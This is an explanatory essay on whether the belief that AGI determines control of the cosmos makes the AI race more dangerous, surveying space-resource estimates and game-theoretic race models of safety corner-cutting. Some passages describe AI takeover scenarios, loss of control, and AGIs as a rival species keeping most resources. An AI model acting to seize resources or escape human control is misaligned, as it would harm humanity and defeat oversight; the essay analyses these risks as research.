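# Does Believing That AGI Decides Who Controls the Cosmos Make the AI Race More Dangerous?

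## What does it mean to say that AGI settles who controls the cosmos?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, including the research that produces better AI. Definitions vary, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a strict one, which requires a system to outperform at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Much of the public debate about AGI concerns jobs, misuse and the loss of human control, and some writers also expect that the first states, firms or coalitions to build it will end up controlling the resources of other stars and galaxies.

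Cosmic resources are the matter and energy of the solar system, other stars and other galaxies that a civilization from Earth could reach. AGI could determine who controls them by giving one actor what the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence calls a "decisive strategic advantage". This is a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination", a phrase quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI; MacAskill and Moorhouse work there.) An actor with that much power on Earth could decide who leaves the planet, when, and with what instructions.

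### How much there is to control

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 20 trillion times the 2 × 10^13 watts or so that humanity uses. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth, as Forethought points out, but even that is several thousand times what people use. Heat limits how far industry can grow on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. An economy that keeps growing as fast as they expect after AGI would therefore have a strong reason to move into space.

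The usual estimate is that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are reachable. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) takes this range from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which assumes probes that can copy themselves from local materials, travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light, and meet no other civilization on the way. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn add that the resources within reach could support something like 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 or more digital minds.

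Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies vary a good deal, mostly because they assume different probe speeds. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing launched today can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *A Map of the Universe* places the boundary at galaxies whose light has a redshift (the stretching that expansion causes) of 1.69, and estimates that radio signals sent from Earth would eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. This is the upper limit, since no probe can outrun a radio signal, and the number of reachable stars falls steeply at lower speeds. A LessWrong forum page, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, lists Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts for three speeds. The star totals below assume 100 billion stars per galaxy.

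| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Reachable galaxies | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | about 1 × 10^19 |
| 80% | 762 million | about 8 × 10^19 |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | about 4 × 10^20 |

Doubling the speed multiplies the number of galaxies by about 36. If a probe held its speed all the way, doubling that speed would double the distance covered and multiply the volume by eight. But a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands, and a slow probe loses proportionally more. Estimates also differ in which galaxies they count and how many stars they assign to each. MacAskill and Moorhouse use about 10 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars, or 10^21 stars, ten times the top of the range in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. All of these numbers depend on the standard model of cosmology, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) warns that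 a revision of that model could change the picture dramatically.

Launching the probes would take little energy compared with the Sun's output. A one-kilogram object at 99 percent of light speed carries about 5.5 × 10^17 joules, so ten billion of them carry 5.5 × 10^27, which the Sun emits in about 15 seconds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the bound as less than a minute. The calculation gives a minimum because it leaves out the energy a real launcher would waste and the extra mass a probe needs to slow down on arrival. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) allows minutes or hours of sunlight for a similar project, which hardly changes the conclusion.

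Probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed would reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade, but most reachable galaxies only after some 30 billion years, so it is fair to ask why anyone now alive would compete for them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that AI might soon bring extreme life extension, and that people who expect to live to enjoy distant benefits have less reason to discount them. Other people care about the far future for moral or ideological reasons, whether or not they expect to see it.

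### Three claims in a chain

The belief that AGI settles control of the cosmos combines three claims:

1. AGI gives one actor, or a few, a commanding lead over everyone else.
2. That lead lasts until someone settles space.
3. Early claims in space then hold.

The three claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gives each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together a one in eight chance. At 80 percent each, the combined chance is about one half.

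AGI could give its developer a commanding lead because it could do AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI can substitute for human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a developer one year ahead of its rivals would hold a lead worth a decade or more of ordinary progress. But several actors could reach AGI at nearly the same time, each with systems that serve its own ends. Bostrom and his co-authors write only that "in some scenarios" the first mover's advantage is strong enough to let it determine the future.

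To last, the lead has to widen or at least stop shrinking. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between two economies stays constant if both grow at the same rate. In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson argues that AGI could speed up growth itself, because output would buy more AI and robot labor, which would produce more output. In a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead of a follower on the same curve. The leader is then larger by a factor of e^(2t+1), which grows from about 20 at t = 1 to about 150 at t = 2.

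Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest, since the other three quarters could combine and grow faster. Forethought concludes that the leader first needs more than half of world output. That may be within reach for the United States, which has about 25 percent. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would put the United States near 70 percent. He finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model on training techniques from American companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, so a leader's own firms would want to sell their AI abroad and have it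 build robots there. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop technology from leaking out, and he does not know whether a government would make that effort.

The claim that early settlers would keep their settlements rests on distance. No follower can overtake a probe already moving at close to the speed of light. Once settlers arrive, they can use a whole star's energy, while any attacker has to cross interstellar space. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that defenders could surround a system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything that hit it at close to the speed of light. Forethought's essay on path-dependence argues that if defense is that much easier than attack, the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, whoever was strongest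 when settlement began would stay strongest.

There is little evidence that defenders would have a lasting advantage in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in a footnote that they know of no canonical discussion of the question, and that popular portrayals of interstellar war suggest attacking and striking first would be an advantage. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an edge until new weapons took it away. Defenders' advantage in space would be permanent only if invention eventually ran out while defense was ahead.

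A winner on Earth could not govern most of such a domain in any ordinary sense. It could only choose what the probes carry at launch. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that a settlement can send a message back to the home galaxy only if it is less than half as far away as the most distant point that light could reach. If settlers move at nearly the speed of light, seven eighths of the volume they eventually settle is beyond that limit. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how choosing what the probes carry might still be enough for control. In its scenario, a regime trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, keeps several copies of its neural weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted. Nobody has built anything like this. If it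 cannot work, the race would decide who sends the first settlers, but would have much less influence on what their descendants do.

All three claims assume that the winner is human. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong essay, disputes this. It argues that AGIs would be a rival species competing for the same finite matter, and that they would probably keep nearly all of it, though humanity might live comfortably on a small share. On that view, developers racing to build AGI would be giving the cosmos away rather than winning it for themselves. The outcome depends on how well they can make AI systems adopt or serve human aims, which is also the work they are most likely to neglect when they hurry.

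### Grabbing resources beyond Earth

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the solar system and the stars as separate problems, beginning with the solar system. Their historical comparison is Russia, a modest regional power in the mid-1500s that had grown 50 times larger by 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbors. Russia later lost that advantage and went through several political upheavals, but it remains powerful today largely because of the land it inherited.

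The same could happen in space on a far greater scale and, the two argue, without a war. A country or company that moved industry off Earth first could come to dominate all others without making them poorer in absolute terms. Followers would be at a physical disadvantage, since they would still have to climb out of Earth's gravity. The two also imagine less exotic moves, such as deploying huge solar farms in orbit or on the high seas, where the law is ambiguous and physical presence is hard to challenge.

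They propose an agreement in advance, because other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if international law clearly forbade exclusive grabs. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* goes further and proposes delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, perhaps through rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. According to the same essay, the relevant parties do not discuss such proposals seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. The essay also says it is unclear which private uses of space resources the existing treaty allows.

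### Earth, then the Sun, then the galaxy

If industry in space can make an actor dominant by itself, AGI may not be the last chance to win. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, builds on this point with a model of three windows in which one actor could take control of the long-term future. In the first, an actor dominates Earth through the most powerful AI or through machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, control goes to whoever dominates the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Control depends on who reaches other stars first only if that contest also ends without a winner. Stone's rough guess is that events on Earth settle about 70 percent of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30 percent, and the race to other stars almost none.

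The case for the solar window rests on how a swarm grows. Collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors, so nearly all of the construction happens at the end, and a small head start becomes a large gap. In Stone's version of the model, a swarm's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that noticed only then would have to spend 80 times as much to catch up, for example $40 billion against an original $500 million. A country far behind economically could in principle overtake the leader by putting its money into space while the leader kept building at home.

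These numbers are uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a swarm takes about 36 years and assumes five years to build each collector. Stone thinks robots after AGI might need only days or weeks, but has not published the calculations behind the revised timetable and asks readers to treat it as a subjective opinion. Stone also concedes that an actor with a swarm and AGI would have reason to fear a rival on Earth with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson replied to the model that Earth alone leaves so much room for growth that one actor could gain a decisive advantage without going to space, and Stone accepts that this may be right.

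The disagreement about the stars is sharper. Stone gives the galaxy almost no weight, because whoever held the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving, and describes this as probably a minority view. MacAskill and Moorhouse take races to other star systems seriously. In both views, though, a contest close to home within decades decides who gets the distant resources. If the solar window in Stone's model is real, the loser of the AGI race may have another chance, and a government that thinks everything depends on the next few years of AI development is overestimating what it stands to lose.

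### Whether it is true, and what it does

Nobody can test the chain in advance. Whether AGI would produce a lasting lead depends on how fast technology spreads in an economy that does not yet exist, and whether settlements would hold depends on weapons nobody has designed. A reasonable person could put the probability of the whole chain at a few percent or well above half.

Believing that AGI settles who controls the cosmos can change how people act whether or not it is true, because beliefs about the size of a prize affect what people will risk for it and what they will accept instead. A government might skip safety tests to reach the galaxies first, even if it is wrong that AGI would give it control of them. The belief can also make sharing more acceptable, since a company might conclude that, with billions of galaxies to divide, it would lose almost nothing by letting a rival have some.

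## Why do competing developers cut safety corners?

Racing means developing AI faster, and with less safety work, than one would without a rival. Race models assume that too little safety work can cause a disaster, such as losing control of AI, that destroys the prize for every competitor. A developer with no rivals would have little reason to hurry and take that risk. Two formal models explain why competing developers might take it even if they all fear the disaster. The models differ on whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make competitors more careful, mainly because they differ on whether one developer's restraint makes that developer any safer.

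### Private gains and shared accidents

In a 2011 summary of a paper on AI arms races, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong reasoned that the benefits of being first would go to one developer, while an accident would threaten all of humanity. A developer that trades safety for speed therefore keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the loss.

Developers can trade safety for speed by using more computing power. This lets AI systems work much faster than people, or run in enormous numbers of copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise the systems in detail. The systems also need very general ways of making decisions, which makes their behavior harder to predict. Shulman and Armstrong thought that states in a race might accept even obviously risky systems, and that the powers most optimistic or most cavalier about the danger would tend to take the lead.

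Nuclear history offers little evidence about how leaders behave when getting a decisive weapon means seriously risking the end of the world. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they calculated that the chance was extremely low. Nobody therefore had to decide whether the weapon was worth a serious risk of that kind.

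A short lead could also matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong argued that, with AI speeding up research, a lead of only a few months might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival. A month spent on safety tests would then use up much of a decisive lead.

### When the winner's own care sets the risk

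*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this reasoning as a game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, made up of its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level p between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − p wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster.

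A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. The loser's share, s = 1 − e, is the value of a rival's safe victory as a fraction of the value of one's own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. The leader's safety level then follows in four steps:

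1. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect p(1 − e), where p is the leader's safety level.
2. To win instead, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below p − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about p − Δ.
3. Cutting is worthwhile if p − Δ is greater than p(1 − e), which simplifies to p > Δ/e.
4. The leader can therefore go no higher than p = Δ/e without provoking the runner-up to undercut it. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can afford complete safety.

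With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, an even chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for staying behind. When the leader is at 0.5, the runner-up expects 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to cut safety further.

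Both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, with an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0.5, and the runner-up would expect 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the runner-up could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to almost 0.7. Each team knows this, so full precautions do not last.

With the same lead, the chance of disaster is 70 percent when enmity is 1 and zero when enmity is 0.3 or less.

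To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race. When it is low, a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety, and near zero the teams take no precautions at all. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

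| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. With μ at 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five.

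Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that does not know its position cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race. A runner-up that knows it is close behind can work out exactly how much to cut. Knowing everyone's capability is not always the worst case, though. If enmity and μ are both 0.2, two teams that know only their own capability face an 89 percent risk, compared with 67 percent if they know both capabilities.

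Total ignorance is more plausible than it sounds, because in 2013 research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work.

The model has no term for the size of the prize. A market and a galaxy enter it in the same way, through enmity. The size of the disaster is there, but hidden in the scale. Only the spacing between the three payoffs affects what a team does, so enmity is equal to

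(value of winning − value of losing to a safe rival) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

In this model, competitors who expect a worse disaster are more careful. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −3, enmity (the loss from losing as a share of the loss from disaster) is one quarter, and a leader who is 0.3 ahead can choose full safety. If disaster is no worse than losing, enmity is 1 and the same leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

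### When the disaster drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. David Tan, who works in finance, adapts a theory of when to make an irreversible investment. The theory normally predicts that people wait when a mistake could be costly.

Two rivals each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost I. If the AGI is safe, the prize is worth V and the follower gets a fraction f of it. The probability that it is safe, p, rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D. The expected payoffs are:

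Leader: (1 − f)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: fpV − (1 − p)D

Each rival wants to be the leader once the first amount exceeds the second. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both, so it cancels. The rivals deploy when

V > I / ((1 − 2f)p).

This formula does not include the size of the disaster. If a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous AGI, and a failure of that AGI would hurt you as much as a failure of yours, fear of disaster is no reason to let the rival go first.

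Deployment is worthwhile in itself only at a much higher value, where the leader's expected payoff is above zero:

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − f)p).

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, each rival loses 100 in a disaster, and the follower gets none of the prize. The rivals deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.25, though the leader breaks even only at 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". At a prize of 10, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20, so both would rather lead.

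If a disaster instead causes a loss of 1,000, the break-even value rises to 251.25, but the rivals still deploy at 1.25. They therefore deploy at an expected loss over a much wider range of prizes, those worth between 1.25 and 251.25. Someone who counted both rivals' losses would want to wait even longer, until the prize was worth 501.25.

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's AGI race because a state that does not attack survives, while a developer that waits has no such safety. Fear of a devastating war deters only the side considering a first strike, and the more devastating the war would be, the more that side would need to gain from striking.

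The prospect of a larger disaster can even hasten deployment if each rival believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 85 percent and its rival's at 80 percent. With a disaster cost of 100, going first seems to reduce the expected loss from 20 to 15. That reduction exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would deploy even if there were no prize. Tan concludes that a limited AI accident, often called a warning shot, would not slow a race by itself. If each side already thought itself the more careful one, the accident could speed up the race by raising their estimates of the disaster cost.

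### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that cuts corners raises the chance that it will cause a disaster, so it has to weigh that risk against the gain. In Tan's basic model, the AGI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, and if one rival does not deploy now, the other will, so neither gains anything by holding back.

In a 2025 game from RAND, a policy research organization, cooperation can be stable if the harm from AGI that does not follow human aims outweighs the advantage of building it first. Tan replies that this game covers the period before a race, when each side can still choose whether to join, and that in a race already under way, the opponent accelerates by default.

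A small change to Tan's example tests how much depends on that default. Suppose there is some chance, q, that the rival will also hold off if you do, and that mutual restraint leaves both sides with zero. Deploying is then better only if

pV − I > q(1 − p)D.

With a prize of 10 and a disaster loss of 100, going ahead is better only if 7 > 20q, where q is the chance that the rival will hold off. Waiting is better once that chance exceeds 35 percent. With a disaster loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 3.5 percent. The disaster has no effect on the choice only if each side is certain that the other will go ahead, and the worse the disaster, the less doubt it takes to make waiting better.

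In other recent models, restraint has some effect, and the prospect of a worse disaster can also stop a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to pause the development of superintelligence or race to it. If the winner has raced, the risk of disaster is 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it wins, it does so safely. When the states are evenly matched and a small edge in capability greatly raises the chance of winning, a state that pauses alone still wins about 18 percent of the time, which lowers the overall risk from 15 to 12 percent.

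Their formulas give two thresholds for the harm from a disaster, measured in units of what a safe win is worth. If the loser gets nothing, both states race when the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, a state pauses whatever its rival does. These numbers depend on simplified assumptions, and Roussel and colleagues treat the contest as a one-time choice. When one state is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the state that is behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

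In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment rather than just once, from stopping completely to going as fast as they can. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Higher risk, faster safety research and more patient firms all favor a slower pace. But equally advanced firms pause only while their AI is not too far past the safe level; otherwise they race. They may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can develop.

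This work also suggests that ignorance is not always safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a game of the same design, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain because firms cannot easily respond to a sprint they cannot see. Tan expects monitoring to help for part of a race. A leader that can verify that its rival is years away can spend more time on safety, but a laggard that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Whether information helps seems to depend on whether competitors want to keep a common pace or only to win.

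### What changes if the loser keeps something

In both main models, the risk falls if the loser gets part of the prize, but the models differ on how large that share must be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when the leader is 0.3 ahead, the risk is 70 percent if the loser gets nothing, 50 percent if the loser's share is 0.4, and zero if it is 0.7. Small increases in the loser's share help as long as the loser values them.

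Tan's model asks for much more. An equal split closes the suicide region completely, because the first to deploy gets no more of the prize than the second and has to pay the cost of deployment as well. Nobody gains by rushing. The smallest fraction that closes the region is

f = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D).

In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the required fraction is 20/41, or about 49 percent. Giving the follower 25 percent would raise the deployment threshold from 1.25 to just 2.5, while the leader would break even only at 35. The required fraction approaches but never exceeds one half as the disaster gets worse. Tan's fraction is a share of the whole prize, so 49 percent for the follower equals a loser's share of about 0.95 when measured against what the winner keeps.

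The result is so demanding because the model leaves out other reasons for restraint. When the disaster cancels out, only the cost of deployment holds the rivals back, and it is tiny next to the prize and the disaster. If rivals had some hope of mutual restraint, as in the calculation with q, a smaller share could be enough. With a 20 percent chance that the rival will hold off, a prize of 10 and the original disaster cost of 100, deploying gains 7 and forfeits 4 if the follower gets nothing. If the follower would get a quarter of the prize, the gain from leading rather than following falls to 3. That is less than the 4 forfeited, so a rival that values restraint this way would wait.

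Both models measure the prize by its value to each side, not its physical size. A small part of the cosmos could therefore be a large share for a loser whose wants it would nearly satisfy, but a negligible share for one who always wants more.

Tan suggests reaching such a split through a windfall clause, an advance promise by an AI developer to give away part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that such a pledge lowers the effective enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, provided that rivals believe it. Tan also proposes that the leader post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if the AGI lacks an independent safety certificate. To align the interests of both rivals, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the loss each would suffer in a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much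 and treats the result as a direction for policy rather than a target.

### If winning does not bring domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to the idea that the winner takes nearly everything. They first present the case for racing as its supporters see it, scoring the outcomes for two countries. A country gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Racing is then better whether the other country holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Only the order of the numbers matters.

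They then revise the scores. Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, because it increases the risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI. Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce several of these risks. Each country now does best by doing what it expects the other to do. This is a trust dilemma, the same structure that Roussel and colleagues find between their two thresholds.

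Several of their doubts about domination concern what a laggard can do. A small lead in capability may not be enough to dominate a rival. A country with AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A rival could also steal the leader's model. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the strongest states. A state about to lose everything might sabotage or bomb data centers.

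A very rapid acceleration in AI research could produce a lead too large for any of this to matter, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of these points conclusive. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman develop the last one. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it, so the assumption that makes a race look necessary also makes it more dangerous.

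Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because they saw no full AGI race in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Because they reject the assumption of a rival certain to race, their argument does not refute Tan's result that the disaster cancels out under that assumption.

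The reply to their objection is that a false belief in domination can start a race just as well as a true one. They partly make this point themselves: a country that races may convince its rivals that they have to race too, so the expectation can fulfil itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) develop the point further. They argue that worry about a rival gaining a decisive advantage might lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, and that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

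The derivation by Armstrong and colleagues shows why one team's belief that the winner will dominate can be enough to make the race dangerous. They give every team the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity enters the calculation, because the leader's safety depends on what would tempt the runner-up to undercut it. Suppose the runner-up thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, while the leader does not believe the winner will dominate. A leader who is 0.3 ahead in capability and still wants to win has to run a 70 percent risk of disaster. Convincing the leader that the prize is smaller than it looks would not help unless the runner-up also changed its mind or the leader was willing to lose.

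The belief can have this effect only if decision-makers hold it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to start a war over it but also slower to guard against losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on the danger they perceive, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 as signs that perceived danger is growing. In the formula for enmity, a stronger belief in domination widens the gap between winning and losing, while a stronger fear of disaster widens the gap between winning and ruin. A government that came to hold both beliefs could become more reckless or more careful, depending on which gap grew proportionally more.

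## Does a larger prize make a racer accept more danger?

In most race models, as in the enmity formula, the size of the prize does not by itself affect how much danger a racer accepts, because a larger prize raises what the racer can gain from haste and what it can lose in a disaster by the same factor. The belief that AGI decides who controls the cosmos can therefore raise risk-taking only if it changes some payoffs more than others.

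### A choice between care and haste

A small example shows how the size of the prize cancels. Its numbers come from no published model and serve only as an illustration. A developer can take care, which gives it a 50 percent chance of winning and no risk of disaster. Or it can hurry, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning if no disaster occurs. Winning is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth the loser's share, s. If d is the chance that haste causes a disaster, the two options are worth:

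Care: 0.5 + 0.5s

Haste: (1 − d)(0.6 + 0.4s)

Haste is the better choice as long as d is below

1 − (0.5 + 0.5s) / (0.6 + 0.4s).

A developer that gets nothing for coming second (s = 0) will accept a risk of up to 16.7 percent. The limit falls to 6.3 percent if second place is worth half as much as winning, and to 1 percent if it is worth 90 percent as much. The limit does not depend on the size of the prize, because a larger prize multiplies the value of both options by the same factor.

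Being far behind can make a developer much more reckless than a larger prize would. When s is zero, the highest risk a developer would accept is 1 minus the ratio of its chance of winning with care to its chance with haste. A leader who could raise its chance from 90 to 95 percent by hurrying would accept a risk of about 5 percent, while a laggard who could go from 5 to 20 percent would accept 75 percent.

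The size of the prize also cancels out in a race that unfolds over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits but risks an event that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once its rival has stopped, a firm compares the percentage by which another step would raise its future profits with the chance that the step would end them. It would take a step that adds 3 percent to profits if the risk were 2 percent, but not if the risk were 4 percent. A market ten times larger would change neither decision.

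How far the firms go depends instead on information and trust. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where another step would be a bad bet even if its rival stood still. If they learn very late that the other has stopped, they may never stop. If they trust each other's rationality too little, they always race until disaster strikes.

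### Two ways the cosmic belief can still raise the risk

The belief can lower the loser's share. A company that loses an ordinary market keeps its other products and can try again, and a country that falls behind in an industry still governs itself. If the winner of the AGI race takes permanent control of everything within reach, the loser never gets another chance. In the example, lowering the loser's share s from 0.5 to 0 raises the acceptable risk from 6.3 to 16.7 percent.

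The limit can rise further if an actor thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, which makes s negative. At s = −0.5, the limit is 37.5 percent. Someone who expects a rival to rule the galaxies cruelly and forever might think this, but few people would think it about losing a market.

The belief can also make today's world look small next to the prize. So far, the disaster in the example has destroyed only what the race would have brought. A real one would also destroy things that already exist, such as lives, wealth and the developer itself. Suppose losing is worth 0, winning is worth v, and a disaster costs K. The options are then worth:

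Care: 0.5v

Haste: 0.6(1 − d)v − dK

The highest acceptable risk is

0.1v / (0.6v + K).

The size of the prize now matters, because K does not grow with it. The limit is about 0.9 percent if the prize is worth a tenth of what disaster would destroy, 6.3 percent if the two are equal, and 14.3 percent if the prize is worth ten times as much. It never goes above 16.7 percent, the limit in the first version of the example. So a government that expected AGI to be worth ten times everything it now has would accept 14.3 percent without considering other galaxies, and even an infinite prize would raise its limit by only 2.4 percentage points.

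Many decision-makers may start close to the ceiling, because K includes only the losses they care about. A young company with few assets and little concern for outsiders has a small K, so even an ordinary commercial prize is much larger than K. A government that cares about its whole population has a much larger K, so the cosmic belief can have a greater effect on how much risk it accepts.

Both effects fit into one formula, in which a safe loss is worth sv instead of 0:

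0.1(1 − s)v / ((0.6 + 0.4s)v + K).

It gives these limits on the risk of disaster:

| Value of winning | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to K | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 times K | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| 100 times K | 16.4% | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Unlimited | 16.7% | 6.3% | 1.0% |

A developer that values AGI as a prize equal to K, with a loser's share of 0.5, accepts a risk of up to 2.8 percent. If it comes to believe that the winner will control the cosmos, a prize worth 100 times K, and that the loser will get nothing, it accepts up to 16.4 percent, almost six times as much. If it expects the same cosmic prize but thinks there will be plenty for everyone, so that losing is worth 0.9 of winning, its limit drops to 1 percent. With an unlimited prize, the belief makes this developer more careful only if the loser's share rises above 0.75, which could happen if a small part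 of the cosmos would nearly satisfy its wants.

### When more competitors mean a race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) seems to use "market size" to mean the number of competing firms rather than the value of the prize. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed.

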